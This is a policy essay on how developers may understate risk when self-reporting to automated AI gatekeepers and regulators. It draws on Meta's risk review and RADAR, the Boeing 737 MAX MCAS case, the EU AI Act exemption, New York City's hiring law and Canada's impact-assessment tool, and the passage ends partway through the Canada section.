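# Understated risk in developers' self-reports to AI gatekeepers, and the checks that deter it

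## What is self-certification to an AI gatekeeper?

Self-certification is an arrangement in which the party seeking approval reports the facts, or the risk level, that determine how closely it will be checked. Taxpayers do this when they file a return, factories do it when they report their own emissions, and AI developers do it under some AI laws. Technology companies now use a newer form, in which a developer describes a planned change to a product and an AI gatekeeper decides from the description which review the change will get. The gatekeeper is an automated system, usually built on a language model. Developers generally want to ship, and a low risk rating lets them ship sooner, so their descriptions may make a change look safer than they have reason to believe it is.

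### Meta's risk review

The best-known case is at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta has had to review its products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and until 2025 human reviewers did almost all of that work. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (May 2025), which drew on internal company documents, described a new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the risks the system has identified and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them before launch. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, and was considering automation even for AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of violent or false content.

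Previously, risk assessors had to approve every update before it could go out to billions of users. Manual review is still available for projects that raise new kinds of risk or where a team wants more feedback, but it is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people still handled "novel and complex issues". It also said that it audits the decisions its automated systems make on projects no human assesses. If a team fills in the questionnaire wrongly and then vouches for its own compliance, an audit may be the only time anyone else looks at the project before something goes wrong. NPR does not report how many decisions Meta audits or how many it overturns.

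The plan met opposition in Britain within a week. A group of charities and experts objected to the automation, and to moving risk assessment from dedicated teams to product teams, in a letter to the communications regulator Ofcom (Molly Rose Foundation, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*, 2025). They asked Ofcom to declare that a mainly automated assessment would not normally count as "suitable and sufficient", the standard in the UK's Online Safety Act. Meta then denied that it used AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*, 2025). Ofcom answered that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it.

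Meta's denial is hard to reconcile with an AI-driven instant decision, unless the company meant that people write the rules and the system only applies them. The difference matters little for self-certification, because a false answer leads to the wrong result under a careful expert's rule just as it would under a model's own judgement. A signature gives the regulator a person to hold responsible, which may make that person more careful, but it adds no information about the product.

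Meta published a fuller account in March 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product. Protti writes that AI pre-fills the documents that start a review, brings up the relevant requirements, and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Manual work is to be "the fallback". In most cases AI makes a first pass, and experts check it for accuracy and concentrate on the novel and high-impact cases.

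This sounds more reassuring than the process NPR described, in which a human gets involved only on request. The difference may reflect a real change over ten months, or only a change of emphasis. Protti does not say whether experts check every first pass or only a sample, how often they disagree with it, or where the pre-filled text comes from. If the AI takes that text from the code, the review includes a fact the developer did not choose. The form only rewords the developer's self-description if the text comes from the developer's own proposal.

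### Describe, rate, route, release

In outline, Meta's process has four steps, which other AI gatekeepers can also follow. The developer describes the change, the gatekeeper rates it, the rating routes it to a fuller or lighter review, and the company releases it. Rating and routing together make up risk triage, which sorts submissions by apparent risk so that only some receive full review. In a full review, qualified reviewers examine the change itself, called the artefact, as well as its description. The artefact may be code, configuration, data access records or test logs.

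The developer's words can enter at every step, and so can a fact from elsewhere.

| Step | What happens | Where the developer's words enter | Where an independent fact could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | The developer tells the gatekeeper what the change does | Questionnaire answers and project proposals | Software fills in answers from code or data access records |
| Rate | The gatekeeper assigns a risk level and requirements | The answers are the input to the rating | The gatekeeper rates the artefact as well |
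| Route | Low-rated changes skip full review | The team says whether the project is novel or needs a human | Fixed rules send sensitive areas to people, and a random draw picks some low-rated changes for audit |
| Release | The team launches the change | The team states that it has met the requirements | Tests on the running product, audits and incident records |

An audit here is a full review of a submission that the gatekeeper rated low-risk, done later or in parallel to test the rating. Unlike the ordinary review of a change rated high-risk, an audit is not prompted by anything in the submission.

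Meta already has some of the tools that the last column calls for. Its *Privacy progress update* describes hundreds of reusable internal requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a set time of a request, along with standard technical solutions and continuous checks that those solutions work. AI tools also look for code that may no longer comply. In October 2026, *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) described privacy controls that sit at the boundary where software accesses data. Such a control acts on the access itself, regardless of what the team wrote on its form. We can fairly safely infer that records from this boundary could confirm or contradict a questionnaire answer about which data a feature uses.

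A second Meta pipeline goes much further in this direction, though it handles individual code changes rather than whole products. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can join the company's codebase without a human reading them first. For a change written by a person, RADAR first applies fixed rules, such as requiring that the author have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, and that the change not touch code subject to financial reporting law. A statistical model trained to predict production incidents then scores the change, and by default only the safest 5% qualify. A language model also reads the code and sorts each part into safe categories, such as the removal of dead code, or risky ones, such as a security flaw. It can approve the change only if every part falls into a safe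 category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

A change that passes all of this can go live at once, and a person reviews it afterwards. That review is close to an audit, since it examines the artefact after an automated system has judged it safe. But RADAR waives the review for changes that also pass a stricter set of tests. This is sensible if the ratings are right, though it means that no one but the author has to look at the changes rated least risky. A dishonest submission would therefore be least likely to be caught if it received the lowest risk rating.

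The conditions are somewhat different for changes from automated tools, where the gatekeeper relies on a track record that nobody can improve by rewording a form. Meta's main AI coding tool works from stored sets of instructions, and each set must show 60 days without a production incident, and few reversals, before its changes can skip human review.

RADAR shows that a gatekeeper can rate the artefact at scale, but not that all of product review could work this way. Code reveals which data a feature reads, but it may reveal little about why the company wants the data, which age group the feature is for, or what the team intends to add next quarter. A questionnaire covers these things because often only the developer knows them.

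### Misreports, errors and disagreements

A low rating can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. A misreport, by contrast, is a statement or omission that makes a submission look less risky than the developer has reason to believe it is. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests nearby friends, and the questionnaire asks whether it uses location data. A developer who knows that the feature reads users' location history and answers "no" has misreported. Describing the feature at length but leaving out the location history would also be a misreport.

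Now suppose the developer answers "no" because she doesn't know that a shared software library requests the user's location. Her answer is an error. Suppose instead that she answers "yes" and explains that the feature stores only the user's city and deletes it after a day. She calls the risk low, but an experienced reviewer would call it moderate. This is an honest disagreement, because she and the reviewer accept the same facts but judge the risk differently.

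The phrase "has reason to believe" covers more than conscious lies. If a colleague had warned her about the library and she chose not to look, her "no" would count as a misreport. In practice, it will often be hard to tell a misreport from an honest mistake. An auditor who inspects the code finds the same undeclared location request whether the developer hid it or missed it, so the inspection can show what share of audited submissions contain a false statement, but not what share contain a lie. Telling the two apart takes further evidence, such as internal messages or a run of mistakes that all favour the developer.

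Inspecting a product's code does not settle disagreements about its risk, and product review may involve many of them. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an article from the advocacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that a product's risk depends on who will use it and in what social setting, which its technical structure does not reveal. They conclude that AI is unsuited to risk assessment because a model can only repeat the patterns of past assessments and so cannot identify new risks. So strong a claim is hard to defend for current models. It is also separate from the complaint about self-certification, which concerns the accuracy of the developer's description. A false description would mislead even a gatekeeper with excellent judgement, though a mediocre one might do well enough with the right facts.

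### Why triage exists

Companies rely on developers' descriptions, even though these may be unreliable, because there are too many changes to review each one in full. Adams and colleagues supply the best evidence of this. At Meta, the number of significant lines in a typical human-submitted code change rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Product reviews are far fewer, at an average of 1,800 a month by Meta's count, but each one has a wider scope.

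The company caused some of the scarcity itself. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, quotes a memo in which Protti told staff that, with more consistent and automated reviews, "we don't need as many roles in some areas". A company that wanted more full reviews could pay for more reviewers, but probably no company could hire them as fast as AI agents now produce code.

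Risk ratings also help because most changes are harmless, so reviewing at random would waste most of the reviewers' time. A decent rating can find many of the harmful changes. To illustrate RADAR's risk model, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged change is six times as likely as the average change to cause an incident. An unflagged change is a little less than half as likely as the average, because the other 90% of changes contain only 40% of the harmful ones. A flagged change is therefore about 13 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one.

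The same arithmetic also means that the model fails to flag four in ten of the harmful changes, even though it scores the code itself. A gatekeeper that rated only descriptions would presumably miss at least as many through error alone, before any developer tried to mislead it.

RADAR's results so far look good. It has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase. Production incidents were one fiftieth as frequent among the changes it reviewed as among other changes, and engineers reversed the reviewed changes a third as often. Most of that gap could come from selection, since the system takes on the changes that look safest, and Adams and colleagues say their estimate is not causal. They also report no sign of worse safety after Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, which is some reason to think the original threshold was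 stricter than necessary.

### How much is known about gaming

There is little direct evidence on whether developers misreport to AI gatekeepers. Adams and colleagues counted incidents and reversals, but did not test whether developers word, split or time their changes to get past the gate. They also point out that their measures leave out some forms of harm. A feature that uses more personal data than its team declared may not crash anything, so it could be counted as a success for years. Meta has a Privacy Red Team that poses as outsiders or insiders trying to get around its controls, which is the right sort of test, but the company's progress update doesn't include any results from it.

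The closest thing to testimony comes from Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, who told NPR that some past self-assessments had "become box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". This is one former manager's recollection of assessments made before the AI system, and it fits careless teams at least as well as dishonest ones.

Measurements have to come from older systems of self-reporting. For decades, tax authorities and environmental regulators have accepted people's reports and checked some of them, so researchers have been able to compare the reports with what the checks found. Their findings apply to AI review only by inference. The inference is strongest where both settings have a party who holds the facts and gains from a favourable report, and a checker who cannot examine everything.

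## Why would developers understate the risk of their own changes?

Developers have a reason to understate risk because they benefit from a low rating, while other people bear most of the harm if the rating is wrong. The most obvious benefit is saving time. Suppose a full review takes three weeks, a low rating gets a decision within a minute, and a team has a feature ready two weeks before the quarter ends. The team can launch that quarter only if it gets the low rating. A low rating may also come with fewer conditions. A reviewer who thinks a feature is risky might require an opt-in screen or a separate version for teenagers, which takes engineering work and may reduce how many people use the feature.

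Developers also get credit for launching. According to NPR, Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other measures. Zvika Krieger, the former Meta director who called some past self-assessments box-checking exercises, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that privacy is not what Meta mainly evaluates them on or "what they are incentivized to prioritize". By his account, product staff don't know enough to assess the risk, and nobody rewards them for trying.

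If the risk rating is wrong, the harm falls mainly on users. A former Meta executive spoke of "negative externalities", the economist's term for harms that a decision imposes on outsiders. Some harms also affect the developer. An on-call engineer whose change crashes a service may have to get up at night to fix it, but a feature that collects too much location history doesn't cause that kind of emergency.

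A company's interests can differ from its teams'. Another former Meta employee told NPR that speeding up risk assessment "almost seems self-defeating", because outsiders examine every new product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. The company faces the resulting fines and bad press, while the team has already received credit for the launch. Meta may therefore want more accurate questionnaires than its teams want to give it. But when an outside regulator does the review, the company is the developer and gains from a low risk rating much as a team does.

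### Five ways to understate

A developer can get a low rating without lying. Suppose the feature that suggests nearby friends reads users' location history.

| Form | Example | What a checker could show to be false |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | The team answers "no" when asked whether the feature uses location data | The answer, by reading the code |
| Omission | The team describes the feature at length but leaves out the location history | Nothing, unless the form required that fact |
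| Minimising description | The team calls the feature "a small improvement to friend suggestions" | Nothing, because "small" is an opinion |
| Favourable category | The team files the feature as an update to an existing product | The category, if the rules define it sharply |
| Division | The team submits the location access, the matching and the notifications as three changes in different weeks | Nothing in any single submission |

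Only a false answer reliably leaves a statement that an auditor can show to be false. An auditor who compares the code with the description can also find an omission, but the team can reply that it did not think the missing fact mattered. A company can prevent that reply by asking about the fact directly, or by making the team state that its list of data sources is complete, so that leaving the fact out requires a false answer.

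Splitting a large change into small ones is harder to deal with, because engineers have good reasons to do it. A reviewer would have to look at a team's submissions together, and even then might see only good practice. A description that plays down the change is harder still, since every word in it may be defensible. A careful team that wanted to mislead would presumably prefer these methods to a false answer. An audit that counts only false statements would then miss much of the understated risk.

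### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of understated risk involves an aircraft reviewed by human regulators, so any lesson for AI gatekeepers is an inference. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and plainly blame both Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but they quote Boeing's internal emails at length and include a good deal of evidence in the company's favour.

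In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

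A lot of money depended on how Boeing described MCAS. The FAA decides how much training pilots need to move to a new version of an aircraft, on a scale from A, which may involve only reading, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. It told customers to expect this, and in July 2014 it announced that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016. Such promises make it harder to be candid, because a higher training level would now have meant letting down customers as well as spending more. One senior employee warned in 2014 that a higher level would have "very severe consequences for the MAX program".

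In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the new software, MCAS. They wrote in a company database, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". An email summarising the meeting warned that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company. The email continued, "Externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim", an existing function that also moved the stabiliser.

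This description minimised MCAS and placed it in a favourable category, but it was not clearly false, because MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. It also seems to have reduced scrutiny. The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the House committee, found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore did not emphasise it or review it in more detail. A panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have required an "issue paper", a document that examines an unusual design question. The panel thought this paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. None of the 88 issue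 papers that the FAA and Boeing produced on the 737 MAX was specifically about MCAS.

Boeing replies that its employees told the FAA about MCAS by name over many years and called it "new". The committee accepts that some of the documents did so, but according to the panel, the information reached disconnected groups in fragments, so nobody at the FAA could easily see what it meant as a whole. Dividing one change into several has the same effect, whether or not anyone at Boeing intended it.

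### How the software outgrew its description

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, at higher speeds and in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. After test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The programme's leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

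Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw the expanded system in flight tests. But the joint panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to cover the expansion. A description can be roughly fair when a developer writes it and badly misleading three years later, even if nobody adds anything false. Software companies presumably face the same risk, since a team can keep changing a product after receiving its risk rating.

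Boeing also omitted an important finding. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond to such a failure within about four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required it to share them with the FAA, and it could find no record of having done so.

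Delegated certification made all of this harder to catch. Under this arrangement, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to judge on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA initially kept approval of a safety analysis that covered MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too in December 2016, three months before it certified the aircraft.

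These representatives are supposed to act for the FAA, though Boeing employs them. One of them agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. Another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not pass the question on to the FAA. At least four saw the documents that recorded the slow test pilot. The representatives therefore knew much of what the FAA did not, but they had no duty to report it, and their employer did not stand to gain if they did.

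### What happened in court

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in an agreement that deferred prosecution. In it, the Justice Department said the FAA had based its decision on pilot training on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. According to Inside Defense, the criminal penalty was nearly $244 million, less than a tenth of the total. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

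The case against the company has since ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, as Fortune (2024) reported, but in May 2025 prosecutors made a deal not to prosecute. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Fortune (2025).

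Relatives of the victims challenged both the deal and the dismissal. The Fifth Circuit put the price of the deal at $1.1 billion and rejected the challenge, holding that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May 2026 it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Civil claims continue. In August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). An investor lawsuit over Boeing's statements about the aircraft's safety was still before the courts in May (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*).

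The sums are large, but the company paid them, years after the FAA had acted on the description. The employees who chose the words in 2013 probably could not have foreseen any of this, so the penalty is unlikely to have deterred them.

### Strategy or ignorance

A sceptic could accept this history and still think that most understatement is innocent, because developers often do not know the risks, tend to believe in what they build, and give vague answers to vague forms. The record on the 737 MAX supports this view. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. In 2016 one engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That answer was wrong, but nothing suggests that the colleague was lying.

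Official reviewers also found fault with the rules. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined the FAA's certification process and its oversight of the powers delegated to Boeing. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established processes, and that limitations in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An unfinished FAA review also identified no breach of the rules. Even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing was being deceptive or only showing poor judgement when it removed MCAS from the manuals and said nothing about the test data.

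Strategy and ignorance probably both played a part, at different stages. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the 2013 meeting, because the people who chose the wording wrote down their reasons. But their notes show only that they wanted to avoid cost and scrutiny, not that they believed MCAS was dangerous, and the version they were describing was much weaker than the one that flew. Strategy can also lead to ignorance. The more dangerous ignorance came later, and the label may have helped cause it by keeping away reviewers who could have found the fault.

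In large organisations, the knowledge may also be spread among many people. Some Boeing engineers knew about the ten-second test, but the two most senior managers on the programme later said they had not known. An employee can fill in a form sincerely even though the company as a whole has reason to know better.

The simplest way to test why developers misreport risk to AI gatekeepers is to look at the direction of their errors. If developers are merely ignorant, some should overstate the risk of their changes, whereas strategic developers will almost always understate it. Optimistic developers will also understate it, so this test cannot distinguish optimism from strategy.

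A better test is whether developers understate risk more when they have more to gain from it. Suppose a feature goes to full review if it will reach more than a million users. Optimistic developers might guess low at any scale, but developers trying to avoid review gain most from guessing low when the true figure is a little over a million. A cluster of estimates just below the line would be suspicious, although an honest team may also limit its launch to stay under it. The auditor would need to compare the estimates with the number of users the features actually reached.

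A company could also run an experiment in which it tells a random half of its teams that their answers will decide their review, and the other half that only the code will. If the first group understates risk more, some of the understatement is strategic. The comparison might miss some strategic understatement, because teams whose answers count may also take more care and make fewer honest mistakes. Meta does not appear to have published such an experiment.

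Internal documents are the most direct evidence. If a team describes a feature as a new use of location history in its design notes but as a small improvement in its questionnaire, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. The Boeing records are persuasive for this reason, but obtaining them took a congressional investigation. A company reviewing its own teams can read their design notes at any time.

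The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can fail against the other, or make it worse. Clearer questions, training and answers filled in from the code should help developers who do not know what their software does. Clearer questions do little to stop a team that wants to mislead, and may show it which answers to avoid. To deter such a team, a company has to make it expect that someone will check its answers and penalize false ones. But if the company punishes every wrong answer, honest developers may start to report trivial risks to protect themselves, and reviewers will again have more than they can read. Krieger's two complaints also call for different remedies. Staff who cannot judge privacy risks need expert help, while for staff who have no reason to try, Meta needs to change what it rewards.

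Most understatements in routine product review are probably innocent, if only because most changes are harmless and their developers have little to hide. Deliberate understatements are likely to be concentrated among the changes where a high rating would hurt the developer most, and those may well include some of the most dangerous changes. Comparing the description with the change itself helps in either case, because an auditor can correct a wrong rating without first deciding whether anyone lied.

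## What happens when AI rules let developers classify their own systems?

Some AI rules let the people responsible for a system decide which legal category it belongs to, and so how much scrutiny it gets. The European Union, New York City and the Canadian government each have rules like this. A public authority usually starts with less information than Meta's gatekeeper, which is inside the company and could read the code, and it may not know that the system exists. The three sets of rules differ most in what an outsider can see when someone decides that a system needs little scrutiny.

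| | EU AI Act | New York City's hiring law | Canada's federal directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | The company that develops the system | The employer that uses the tool | The department that will use the system |
| Who can see a low classification | Anyone, through a public database, except in policing, migration and border control | Nobody outside the employer | Anyone, once the department publishes its results |
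| Who can contradict it | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The city's consumer and worker protection agency | Peer reviewers at the higher levels, and the Treasury Board |
| What a wrong one costs | Corrective work, plus fines for deliberate evasion or failure to correct | Civil penalties, starting at $500 | No fine |

### The EU's exemption

The AI Act attaches many of its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Most of these systems qualify because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. The company that develops a high-risk system, called the "provider" in the Act, must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, test it and report serious incidents.

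Article 6(3) offers a way out. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. A listed system is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of these things:

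- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

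Suppose a company sells software that summarises CVs before a recruiter reads them. The company could call this a preparatory task. If the summaries also say how well each applicant suits the job, the software evaluates people and the company loses the exemption. The difference may be only a sentence or two in the output, and the company is the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

Nobody has to approve that judgement before the product goes on sale. Under Article 6(4), the provider must write down its assessment beforehand, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks.

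### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date of these rules for Annex III systems, including the exemption, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the rules start on 2 August 2028. It is therefore too early to know how many providers will claim the exemption, or how many will claim it wrongly.

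Most systems already on the market before the start date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway. Providers will therefore also have to judge whether a redesign of their own product is significant, and they will have a reason to understate the change.

The amendments kept registration but shortened the form. A provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system. It still has to give the system's name, intended purpose and status, and say which of the four conditions it relies on. A reader of the database will be able to see that the CV company claims to do preparatory work, but not its grounds for the claim. For policing, migration and border control, the entry omits the condition as well, and goes into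 a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

The Parliament and Council justified the shorter form partly by saying that these systems do not pose a significant risk. This is somewhat circular, because the provider's grounds would have helped outsiders judge whether that was true. But the loss may be small, because a provider that wanted to mislead could have written a plausible summary, and the authorities can still demand the full assessment.

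A larger gap is that the database includes only some low classifications. A provider registers its system if it accepts that the system belongs in a listed area but claims the exemption. It files nothing if it decides that the system is outside the list, so a provider hoping to avoid attention would presumably choose that classification.

### Catching a wrong classification in Europe

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the second route harder to take. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider says in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. According to the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. This is a good check because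 companies have reason to describe a system differently to regulators and customers. The CV company may want regulators to think that its software merely tidies documents, but it wants employers to think it finds better staff. It can make the two accounts agree by toning down its advertising, but it may then lose sales.

The draft guidelines also address the tactic of splitting a product into parts that look harmless. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider must assess a split system as a whole and can exempt only components that are genuinely separable and play no part in the high-risk purpose. The guidelines will not bind the courts. They are also late, since the Act set a deadline of February 2026. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

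An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a provider misclassified a system must evaluate that system. The reason may come from the database, the authority's own checks, or a complaint, which anyone can submit. But the Act sets no audit rate for exempted systems, so an authority could meet its duty while examining very few of them.

Misclassification also hides some of the evidence that would expose it. The duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, as does an individual's right to an explanation of a decision based on an Annex III system. If the CV company wrongly claims the exemption, a rejected applicant may never learn enough to complain. The authority's own checks are therefore more important, even though people have a right to complain.

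Article 80 provides for fines if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk rules, or if the provider fails to bring the system into line by the authority's deadline. The maximum is probably €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, since that is the limit for breaches of a provider's main duties. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and the lower figure again applies to smaller companies.

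Article 80 therefore treats a deliberate misreport more harshly than an error. That is fair to honest providers, but proving a company's motive may require internal emails, as it did at Boeing. A provider that is caught but corrects the problem on time may face little more than the compliance work it had postponed. If it misses the deadline, the authority can order it to withdraw the product.

### New York City's hiring law

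New York City has more experience with self-classification, and it is not encouraging. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the law mainly requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of the tool every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

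The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can rarely tell how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the law does not have to register that decision or explain it to anyone.

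In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined the law from a job seeker's perspective by having 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The figures do not show how many employers in the city were breaking the law. Some of those for which the students found no documents may not have used such a tool. Some may have used one but given its scores too little weight for the law to apply, and some may have posted their documents where the students did not find them. The rest would have been breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no documents cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

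An employer that posts no report can therefore simply say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, which may well be true. But the employer also has a reason to reach that conclusion, because doing so saves the cost of an audit and avoids publishing figures that might show bias. We cannot tell from the students' counts how often employers reached it for that reason, and a missing report is not by itself evidence of a misreport.

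In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 over the law's first two years. It re-examined companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

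If all 17 were real violations, the city's checks found only about 6% of them. That figure is very rough because the auditors called the violations potential, and some of the conduct may have been lawful, which would make the city's record look better. The auditors may also have missed violations, especially by employers that disclosed nothing. The comparison is still more informative than the students' survey, because two sets of reviewers looked at the same companies and one found far more to question. The city probably should have followed up with at least some of the employers whose silence it accepted.

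Part of the explanation, according to the Comptroller's summary (republished by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), is that the department had trouble spotting non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Candidates could not make up for this because they often did not know that a tool had screened them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city promised improvements, and the Comptroller's 13 recommendations push it towards looking for violations itself.

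The penalties are modest, at $500 for an employer's first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, but they can add up because each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately. The city penalises employers for a missing audit or notice, not for concluding that the law did not apply. An employer that misjudged its position in good faith is therefore treated much the same as one that never looked at the law.

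Europe's database fixes part of New York's problem. A provider that claims the exemption must leave a public record, so authorities at least have a list to sample from. But a provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III will leave no record, and European authorities, like New York's, will have to work out what the absence means.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has its departments classify their own automated systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers only systems in production that make administrative decisions about people or related assessments. Before a system goes live, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

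The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* asks 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, on topics such as the type of decision, the algorithm and the data, and gives points for each answer. Level I covers projects with up to 25% of the available risk points, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces the project's risk score by 15%.

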